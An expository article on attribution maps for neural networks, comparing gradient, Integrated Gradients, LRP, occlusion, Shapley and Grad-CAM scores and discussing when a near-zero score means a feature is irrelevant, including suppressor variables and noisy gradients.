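# Attribution maps for neural networks: making near-zero scores mean irrelevance, and comparing methods

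## What do the numbers in an attribution map mean?

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a neural network. In an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heatmap with the same layout as the image. In text, the parts are tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers use attribution maps to debug networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also gives the example of a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a network's prediction and can take the network's weaknesses into account. Each map is for one output of one model on one input, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has one map for the class "cat" and another for the class "dog".

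The common attribution methods define their scores quite differently. The definition determines whether a heatmap can be read in the natural way, with strong colours marking what mattered and scores near zero marking what did not.

### The output and a small example

For each class c, an image classifier computes a number S_c(x), called the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ). If one logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the ratio of that class's probability to any other's is multiplied by about 2.7.

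Attribution methods usually work on the logit of a class rather than its probability, which can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for a related task, generating images that maximise the output for a class. Below, f(x) is the logit of the class in question.

A model with three features is enough to show what each method computes:

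f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃, at the input x = (1, 2, 5).

The output is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. The third feature has the largest value but no effect on the output. Several methods also need a reference input x′, which many papers call the baseline, to represent "feature absent". Here x′ is (0, 0, 0), which gives an output of 0.

### Scores from gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues started from linear models, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image by a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion), whose weights are the gradient at that image. One backward pass computes all of these weights. In the example the gradient is (3, −1, 0) at every input. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values, so their map for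 the example would be (3, 1, 0), without signs. For colour images they used the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels. A zero means that, to first order, a very small change to the pixel would not change the output. A large change, such as deleting the pixel, could still alter it.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores are now (3, −2, 0), and they sum to 1, which is f(x) − f(0). The multiplication also changes what the scores mean. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more capital in the second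 investment. But the first has the higher gradient times input, because it contributed 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000. A feature's gradient times input is zero if either its gradient or its value is zero. If x₁ were 0 in the earlier example, its score would be 0 even though its weight would still be 3.

Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line from the reference input to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

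IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The gradient of the example is constant, so the scores are again (3, −2, 0). A zero means that the feature has the same value as in the reference input, or that its gradient averages to zero along the line. In the second case, the feature can still affect the output. For g(x) = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with the same all-zero reference, the gradient for x₁ falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line, so x₁ gets a score of zero. Yet setting x₁ to 0 would change the output from −1 to 0.

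Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works backwards from the output. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the logit, and each layer passes its relevance to the layer below in proportion to what each lower unit contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ.

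*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents this as a generalisation of the linear model, in which feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. In the example, the contributions are 3, −2 and 0. They sum to 1, which is also the output's relevance, so the scores are again (3, −2, 0). Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability (the ε-rule) or give extra weight to positive contributions.

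*What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP scores as evidence for a decision, evidence against it, or a sign that the input is "rather uninvolved and irrelevant". Under LRP's propagation rule, however, a zero means only that no relevance arrived at the input, or that positive and negative amounts cancelled there. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input for networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), so a zero from gradient times input has the same two possible causes in these networks.

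### Scores from taking parts away

Occlusion measures a change in the output directly. To find out whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013) slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. Their maps plot the probability that remains, so low values mark the regions that matter. Later work usually plots the difference f(x) − f(x with part i replaced), so a positive score means that the part supported the class. Replacing each feature of the example with 0 in turn gives outputs of −2, 3 and 1, and therefore scores of 3, −2 and 0.

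A zero from occlusion means that the output stayed the same when the method replaced only that part of the input with a particular filler. The scores also depend on the size of the part. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with squares of several sizes, and the map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game, take many removals into account. They need a value function v(S), a rule that states what the model outputs when only the features in a set S are present. The simplest such rule sets the absent features to their reference values. One then adds the features one at a time in random order and notes how much the output changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value is the expected change over all orders:

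φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In the example the order x₃, x₂, x₁ takes the output from 0 to 0, then to −2, then to 1. The other five orders give the same changes per feature, so the Shapley values are (3, −2, 0).

A Shapley value of zero means that the changes average to zero. They may all be zero, or they may cancel, as in g(x) = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ above, where x₁ adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second. Exact computation requires v for all 2^d sets, which is infeasible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Users of Shapley values therefore rely on sampling or score larger parts of the image instead of single pixels.

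### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a number of feature maps Aᵏ, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position of a coarse grid (14 by 14 in two of the networks they used). Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the logit over all positions of a feature map, which gives that map one weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

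L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Interpolation enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded the negative values because they wanted only the regions that count in favor of the class; in their experiments, maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. A zero in a Grad-CAM map can therefore mean that a position has no bearing on the class or counts against it.

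The three-feature model has no convolutional layer, but we can treat its inputs as three positions in a single feature map. The average gradient is then (3 − 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and the map is 2/3 · (1, 2, 5), or about (0.67, 1.33, 3.33). The third position gets the highest score even though it has no effect on the output, because its value is multiplied by the average gradient instead of its own gradient, which is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a later variant, HiResCAM, as a correction of this fault. HiResCAM multiplies each position's value by its own gradient, so the third position gets zero.

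| Method | Unit of the scores | Sign | Scores in the example | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | logits per unit of input | signed, unless the user takes absolute values | (3, −1, 0) | no fixed meaning |
| Gradient times input | logits | signed | (3, −2, 0) | f(x) − f(0) if the model is linear |
| Integrated Gradients | logits | signed | (3, −2, 0) | f(x) − f(x′) |
| LRP | logits | signed under the basic rule | (3, −2, 0) | f(x), less any share that bias terms absorb |
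| Occlusion | logits or probability | signed if it plots differences | (3, −2, 0) | f(x) − f(x′) if the model is linear |
| Shapley values | unit of the value function | signed | (3, −2, 0) | v(all features) − v(none) |
| Grad-CAM | logits, from averaged gradients | never negative | (0.67, 1.33, 3.33) | no fixed meaning |

### Completeness

The last column of the table concerns completeness, the property that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the reference input x′. Integrated Gradients has this property for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. Along the straight line from x′ to x, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from x′ to x gives f(x) − f(x′), and each feature's score is the integral of its term in the sum.

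According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives a score's magnitude and sign their meaning. In a complete map, a score of −2 means the feature subtracted two logits from the total. This matters most where people use the output as a quantity; Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums.

Completeness does not, however, guarantee that an irrelevant feature scores zero. In the example, the scores (2, −2, 1) also sum to 1, yet they give one logit to x₃, which has no effect on the output. A separate requirement rules these scores out: if the output does not depend on a feature, that feature's score must be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b), and others call it the dummy axiom. The plain gradient satisfies it but is not complete. LRP can be complete and still violate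 it, because under certain propagation rules, as Sarpong and Commey note, a feature with no influence can receive relevance.

The dummy axiom also guarantees only that an irrelevant feature gets a score of zero. A reader of a heatmap needs the converse, that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant. The converse holds in the three-feature example because the model is linear and x₃ differs from its reference value, so the score of x₃ is 5 times its weight and can be zero only if the weight is zero.

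### What changes in a deep network

Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-rule LRP, one-feature occlusion and a related method, DeepLIFT, all give the same scores when the model is linear. The scores of any group of features then add up to the drop in output when the group is removed. In a nonlinear model, such as a deep network, none of these methods can have this property for groups of every size, because one number per feature cannot capture how features act together. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues found that the methods agreed almost perfectly on a very shallow, nearly linear network that classified film reviews.

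A single nonlinear unit can produce a misleading zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and accounts for the entire output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) observes that gradient times input is also zero. Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give 1. With a smooth curve, the score is close to zero rather than exactly zero. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) has a gradient of about 0.034 at x = 1, while its output differs from the reference output by about 0.993.

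When two features interact, averaging gradients along a line can still give a relevant feature a score of zero. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values give (½, ½), and Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this case to compare the two methods, consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Occlusion gives (1, 1), since setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Someone who saw only the Integrated Gradients map might therefore wrongly dismiss x₂ as irrelevant.

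This raises two practical questions. Can a reader ignore a region whose score is near zero? And can a reader compare two maps of the same prediction when one is in logits and the other in probabilities, when one has lost its signs, or when the plotting step has rescaled the scores to range from 0 to 1, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes for Grad-CAM?

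## What makes an input region irrelevant?

Researchers use "irrelevant" in at least four senses, and a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but indispensable in another. Whether a reader can ignore a region with a score near zero therefore depends on which sense is meant.

A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. For example, x₃ is functionally irrelevant in 3x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃. The dummy axiom uses this condition, which corresponds to the game theory concept of a "null player", who adds nothing to any group.

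A feature is unnecessary if the model's decision stays the same when the feature's information is removed. The decision is either the predicted class or the side of a threshold on which the output falls. This definition applies to one input at a time. Whether a feature is unnecessary also depends on what replaces it and on whether other features are removed at the same time.

A feature xᵢ is statistically uninformative if it is independent of the target y, the quantity to be predicted, meaning that p(xᵢ, y) = p(xᵢ) · p(y) for all values of xᵢ and y. Whether a feature meets this definition depends only on the data, not on the model.

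Formal irrelevance comes from work that applies logic to classifiers. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their input values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is formally irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

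Of the three senses of irrelevance that concern the model, functional irrelevance is the strongest. It implies formal irrelevance, because a sufficient set that contained the feature would remain sufficient without it. Formal irrelevance in turn implies that the feature is unnecessary, because some minimal sufficient set leaves it out, so replacing its value cannot change the prediction. Even replacing all the formally irrelevant features at once cannot change the prediction, since a minimal sufficient set contains none of them. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the examples below show.

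Statistical uninformativeness is not part of the chain. If a data set contains an exact copy of its most informative feature and the model gives the copy a weight of zero, the copy is functionally irrelevant but as informative as the original.

### When either feature would be enough

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

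Occlusion replaces x₁ with 0. The output stays at 1 because x₂ is still 1, so x₁ scores 0. x₂ scores 0 for the same reason, so the whole map is blank. Yet replacing both features together lowers the output to 0.

For Shapley values, the value function is v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 1. Whichever feature joins first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each scores ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.

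Each feature is unnecessary on its own, but neither is irrelevant in the other two senses that concern the model. At (0, 0), changing either one changes the output, so neither is functionally irrelevant. At (1, 1), {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal sufficient sets, so neither is formally irrelevant. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips and the target is their OR, both are also informative, because the target is 1 with probability 3/4, and knowing that either input is 1 raises that probability to 1.

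The zeros from occlusion correctly show that the decision would survive the loss of any one of those features, but they mislead someone who wants to discard all of them together. The same problem can arise with a photograph of two dogs, since a network may still recognise "dog" when a grey square covers either one alone.

The Shapley scores show that both features matter, but not that either alone would have been enough. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 also receives the scores (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1), even though removing either feature halves its output.

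### A useful feature that carries no information

In the OR example, the data could make both features informative. A suppressor is a statistically uninformative feature that a good model still uses because it helps cancel noise in another feature.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) begins with a signal z that is either −1 or 1. The task is to recover z from two measurements, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise. Predicting z from x₂ alone is no better than guessing. But the linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z.

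Suppose that z = −1 and η = 5, so the input is (4, 5) and the output is −1. With a reference of zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (4, −5), because the model is linear. The statistically uninformative feature, x₂, gets the larger score in absolute value. These scores accurately describe the model's arithmetic. Replacing x₂ with 0 changes the output to 4 and flips the decision, so x₂ is necessary for the decision on this input.

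Plausible suppressors are easy to find. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who saw a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex. In images, lighting, weather or a watermark can be a suppressor. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might use a watermark to remove its effect on the object underneath.

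In practice, a second measurement rarely captures the noise perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues therefore also analyse a model in which

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²).

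The factor α only scales the weights to unit length. If c is 0, the noise in x₂ gives no information about the noise in x₁, so x₂ gets no weight. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, c · s₁/s₂ is about 1.01 and the weights are about (0.70, −0.71). A gradient map would then score the uninformative feature x₂ about as highly as the informative feature x₁.

The weight on x₂ improves accuracy. With these settings, a classifier that uses x₁ alone is right about 87% of the time, while the optimal classifier, which also puts weight on x₂, is right about 97% of the time.

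Keeping only the highest-scoring features does not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues show that with c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

### Methods that give the suppressor zero

Haufe and co-workers proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. Instead of a feature's weight, they report the covariance between the feature and the model's output across the data. They named the resulting set of scores the pattern. For x₂ it is

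Cov(x₂, f) = w₁ · Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂ · Var(x₂).

The covariance of the two features is c · s₁ · s₂, about 0.506, so the score is 0.703 · 0.506 − 0.711 · 0.5 = 0. The result is exactly zero for any c, since the terms are α · c · s₁ · s₂ and −α · c · s₁ · s₂. The optimal weights subtract from x₁ precisely the part of its noise that x₂ can predict, and what remains is uncorrelated with x₂. The same calculation gives x₁ a score of about 0.91. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for x₁ leaves out the variance of z and would give 0.20. The zero for x₂ is unaffected.)

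They derive the scores that about a dozen methods give for this classifier. The table applies their results to the settings above, using a reference of zeros where a method needs one.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP with features treated as independent | 0.70 · x₁ | −0.71 · x₂ |
| LIME (fits a linear model to outputs near the input) | proportional to 0.70 | proportional to −0.71 |
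| Pixel flipping (rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Nearest counterfactual (smallest change that brings the output to the decision boundary) | −0.70 · f(x) | 0.71 · f(x) |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |
| M-plot (average output among data points with a given value of the feature) | varies with x₁ | 0 |
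| FIRM (standard deviation of the M-plot) | above 0 | 0 |

In SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, the suppressor's score depends on the value function. The marginal version averages the output over the absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, and it gives x₂ a non-zero score. The conditional version respects correlations, but it also gives x₂ a non-zero score. The average output given x₂ alone is zero, so x₂ adds nothing if it is added first. But if x₁ is already present, x₂ reveals how much of x₁ is noise, so the average output changes, and half of that change is attributed to x₂.

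A third value function measures how well a set of features predicts the target across the whole data set. The suppressor's Shapley value is zero if the analyst computes this function from the weights of the one trained model, but nonzero if the analyst trains a new model for every set of features.

LRP's usual rules give x₂ nonzero relevance. PatternAttribution, a variant of LRP, also multiplies each weight by the pattern and gives x₂ zero relevance in this linear setting.

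Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods that give x₂ a zero score all use the statistics of the training data, including its correlations. The weights alone could not reveal that x₂ is a suppressor, because in another data set the same weights might combine two independent pieces of evidence. Using the data does not guarantee a zero score, however, since conditional SHAP uses it and still gives x₂ a nonzero score. The proof covers only a linear classifier, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) has since extended the pattern to nonlinear models.

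### Does importance require association with the target?

Haufe's group regards the non-zero scores as errors. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) define the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature it gives a non-zero score is associated with the target. An associated feature may still score zero.

Haufe and colleagues base their argument on how people use attribution maps. A radiologist who sees high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss a sound model. An auditor who finds a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, in a hiring model may conclude that the model discriminates, when the model may only be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features. A scientist may report a highlighted brain region as a correlate of a disease. In each case, they argue, the reader assumes an association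 that most methods do not establish. They accept the dummy axiom as a sensible check, but it cannot prevent these mistakes because it concerns only the function that the model computes.

A natural objection is that an attribution map is supposed to describe the model, and the model does use x₂. Haufe's group accepts much of this. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish the features that influence the decision, {x₁, x₂}, from those related to the target, {x₁}, and say that most methods are meant to identify the first set. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model uses. In the Gaussian example, a developer who dropped x₂ because the pattern assigns it zero would reduce the accuracy from 97% to 87%.

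"The model uses x₂" can mean that editing x₂ alone changes the output, or that x₂ and the output vary together in the data. When x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, only the first is true of the output x₁ − x₂. An increase in the noise η raises both measurements equally and leaves the output unchanged, so across real cases the output is independent of x₂. Gradients and occlusion describe the effect of editing x₂. The pattern describes how x₂ and the output vary together, which is closer to what the radiologist or the scientist wants to know.

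The association criterion has a more serious difficulty with features that are informative only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coins, and let the target y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (their exclusive OR, or XOR). Neither feature alone gives any information about y, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property must give both features a score of zero, so a model that predicts y perfectly would have a blank map. Martin and Haufe themselves acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* (2026) that measuring importance one feature at a time is insufficient, because interactions can create information that no single variable has.

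Testing features jointly is not enough to repair the criterion, because a suppressor also becomes informative when combined with other features. Martin and Haufe trace this to collider bias. In the suppressor example, x₁ is a "collider" because both z and the noise cause it, and fixing a collider's value creates an association between its causes. If x₁ is 6, the noise must be 5 or 7, so if x₂ is 5, z must be 1.

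The XOR case also shows why the data alone cannot determine whether a feature is relevant. Suppose that y and x₂ are independent fair coins and that x₁ is their XOR. Then x₂ is noise that scrambles the signal in x₁, like a suppressor. Yet every combination of x₁, x₂ and y has the same probability as when x₁ and x₂ were the coins and jointly caused y. Whether x₂ is half of the cause or noise depends on how the data were generated. The full title of Martin and Haufe's paper says that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context".

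For most uses of a heatmap, it seems best to separate whether the model responds to a region from whether the region is related to the target. A non-zero gradient or occlusion score is evidence only that the model responds to the region. A zero from a pattern method is no reason to delete the region, because the model may still respond to it.

### Shapley scores for formally irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a separate criticism, which concerns only the model. It argues that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for formally irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. The examples are small enough to compute by hand, so approximation error does not explain the result.

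*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set and x₂ is formally irrelevant. But x₂ is not functionally irrelevant, because changing it changes the output whenever x₁ is 0.

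The value function here is the average output over all inputs that agree with the features in S:

- v(∅) = (1 + 1 + 1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.75
- v({1}) = 1
- v({2}) = (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25
- v({1, 2}) = 1

If x₁ joins first, it adds 0.25, and if it joins second, it subtracts 0.25, so its Shapley value is zero. The irrelevant feature x₂ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it scores 0.25. A reader of this map would wrongly conclude that x₂ matters and that x₁, which alone determines the output, does not.

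Using a reference input would not remove the problem. If absent features take the value 0, the scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature, x₂, still scores higher. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same problem, counting two outputs as the same if they differ by less than a small tolerance.

Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a function of four binary features that outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Because the other three features are all 0, the output would be 0 for either value of x₁, so x₁ is formally irrelevant. Changing any one of the others to 1 would change the output. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.1719, while each of the three relevant features has −0.1198.

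Marques-Silva and Huang compared Shapley values with formal relevance for all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables, at all 16 inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, a formally irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input.

These percentages are higher than the corresponding figures for single inputs. If each function at each input counts as one case, an irrelevant feature received a non-zero score in about 75% of the paper's cases, but an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in only about 10%. The survey also gives every possible truth table equal weight, and trained networks are not random truth tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables, but this does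 not establish how often they occur in practice.

### Is the value function to blame?

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". Later papers from the same line of work identify a narrower fault. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the problems "result solely from the choice of characteristic function". This is the game-theoretic name for the value function, which supplies the numbers that Shapley's formula divides among the input features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) credits two 2020 papers with the observation that a different value function produces different scores.

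One can also defend the average-based value function as a measure of how knowing features' values changes the expected output. In the four-feature example, 3 of the 16 possible inputs have an output of 1, and all three have x₁ = 0. Learning that x₁ is 0 therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive score for x₁ reflects this change. The score is misleading when someone takes it to mean that x₁ helped to fix the output at this particular input.

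Létoffé and colleagues recommend replacing the value function with one based on formal relevance, where v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their two-feature example, v is 1 for {1} and {1, 2} and 0 for the other sets, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the OR example, both features still score 0.5. With this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is formally irrelevant, whereas the dummy axiom alone doesn't guarantee that a zero score means irrelevance. If the scores are computed correctly, a reader can therefore replace all the zero-scored features at once without changing the prediction.

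The guarantee is hard to obtain for a large network, because testing whether a set of features is sufficient means showing that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the prediction. Complex models have no efficient test for this. For these models, the group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It counts a set as sufficient if every sampled input that shares the set's values also has the same prediction. With images, a few pixels may count as sufficient only because no other image in the sample shares their values, so a zero score computed this way no longer guarantees that the prediction would stay the same under every change.

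Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). When they ranked the SHAP scores by absolute value, the average overlap was 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers, 0.31 on census data and 0.00 for a convolutional network on 20 images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, but this describes the digit results far better than the iris results. The comparison shows that the choice of value function can change a ranking completely, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful to a given reader.

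The new value function also discards information. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no score can be negative, and the scores sum to 1 for any model whose prediction can change. Each score is a feature's share in guaranteeing the prediction. A reader who wants to know how much a region added to the class's logit, or whether it counted against the class, needs a different map.

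## Why do irrelevant regions receive non-zero scores?

A heatmap for an image of a dog in front of a plain wall often has non-zero scores scattered over the wall. A background score is the score a method gives to a region that is irrelevant in one of the senses above. Some background scores reflect a real but unimportant response in the network. Others come from the method's arithmetic and would appear even if the network ignored the region.

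### Irregular gradients

A pixel can have a large gradient and still have little effect on the output. Suppose a pixel's brightness x, between 0 and 1, adds 0.01 · sin(1000x) to the logit. Changing the pixel can't move the logit by more than 0.02, but the gradient, 10 · cos(1000x), varies between −10 and 10. A pixel with a constant gradient of 3 can move the logit by 3, yet would often get a lower score. The score is also unstable, because a change in brightness of 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, can turn a gradient of 10 into one of −9.9.

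Deep ReLU networks have a similar irregularity, because the gradient jumps whenever a small change to the input switches some units on or off. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), in a plain ReLU network with L layers and random weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls as 1/2^L, and the gradients increasingly resemble white noise. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that an image classifier's gradients also fluctuate sharply between two versions of a picture that look identical to a person.

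SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. For the pixel above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 reduces the largest possible average gradient from 10 to about 0.1. With only 50 copies, however, the average would still have a random error of about 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies another source of the remaining noise: the added Gaussian noise pushes some pixels outside the data set's range of values, with a probability of up to 12.62%, and the gradients there add more noise.

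Irregular gradients might still reflect something the network has learned. Kim, Seo and colleagues (*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, 2019) tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random noise. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the trained network's gradient maps were non-zero there.

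A non-zero gradient correctly shows that the output responds to a small change in the patch. The patch is therefore functionally relevant to this network, even though it is statistically uninformative, and Kim and colleagues go too far in calling such maps untruthful.

Kim and colleagues attribute these scores to networks doing little to filter out irrelevant features. A pixel has a non-zero gradient only if active units connect it to the output through every layer. In 100 images, blocking activations from the object affected the decision more than blocking those from the background. Yet the convolutional layers seemed to pass on object and background features about equally often, though the researchers judged this by eye. In a larger network, Inception V4, small gradients on a uniform background grew from layer to layer on the way back to the input. They therefore proposed applying a threshold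 at every layer.

It remains unclear whether the noise in irrelevant regions encodes real features of the model or results from the limits of the method (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025).

### Backward rules that redraw the image

Some methods modify the gradient's backward pass and produce much cleaner maps. At each ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes back only through units that were active for the input image. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero. DeconvNet, or deconvolution, sets negative gradients to zero but ignores which units were active.

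*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a small convolutional network with many random filters. Such a network has learned nothing, so its map ought to be noise.

The proof starts from a small patch of the image, y. A filter w is active on the patch only if w · y is positive, so all the active filters point partly in the direction of y. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive weights in the next layer. Their random differences cancel and their shared direction remains, so the sum looks like the patch. The sums for overlapping patches together reconstruct the image. The ordinary gradient also includes filters with negative weights, which subtract about as much of the patch as the others add, so only noise is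 left.

After training, the first layer mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map becomes a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs, using the image classifier VGG-16. The maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet differed far less between classes than gradient maps did. When a tiny perturbation made the network classify a panda as a "busby" (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed markedly, but the other two hardly did.

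Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in versions of LRP that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units and uses the matrix

A = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7].

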